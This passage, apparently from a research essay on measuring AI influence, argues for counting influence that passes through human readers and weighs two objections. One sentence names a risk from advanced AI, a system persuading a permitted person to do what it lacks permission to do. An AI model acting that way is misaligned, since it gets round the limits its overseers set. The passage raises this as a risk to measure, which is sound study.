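The strongest argument for counting influence through readers is that almost all long-range influence works this way. A trust deed leads to school fees being paid thirty years later only because solicitors, bankers and a school bursar follow its terms. A measure that excluded effects passing through other people would treat the signer's influence as ending at the document. It would also miss one of the main risks from advanced AI, which is that a system without permission to do something could persuade a person who has permission to do it.

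The first of two serious objections is that the count treats readers as passive conduits. Someone who learns a true and useful fact and someone who falls for a lie each add one to the number of people influenced. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, saying that power and harm are different and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. This objection limits what one can conclude from the count, but it isn't a reason to omit it, because a doctor who persuades a thousand patients to stop smoking has still influenced a thousand people.

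The other objection is that the counting has no natural end. Readers influence other readers, and if each person who changes their mind changes at least one more on average, the total grows until there is no one left to influence. A researcher has to choose where to stop, just as they have to choose a sensor or a horizon. The choice is less misleading if the researcher reports what was counted, over what period and against what alternative, for example "100,000 more people in plan A after one year than if the assistant had recommended plan B".
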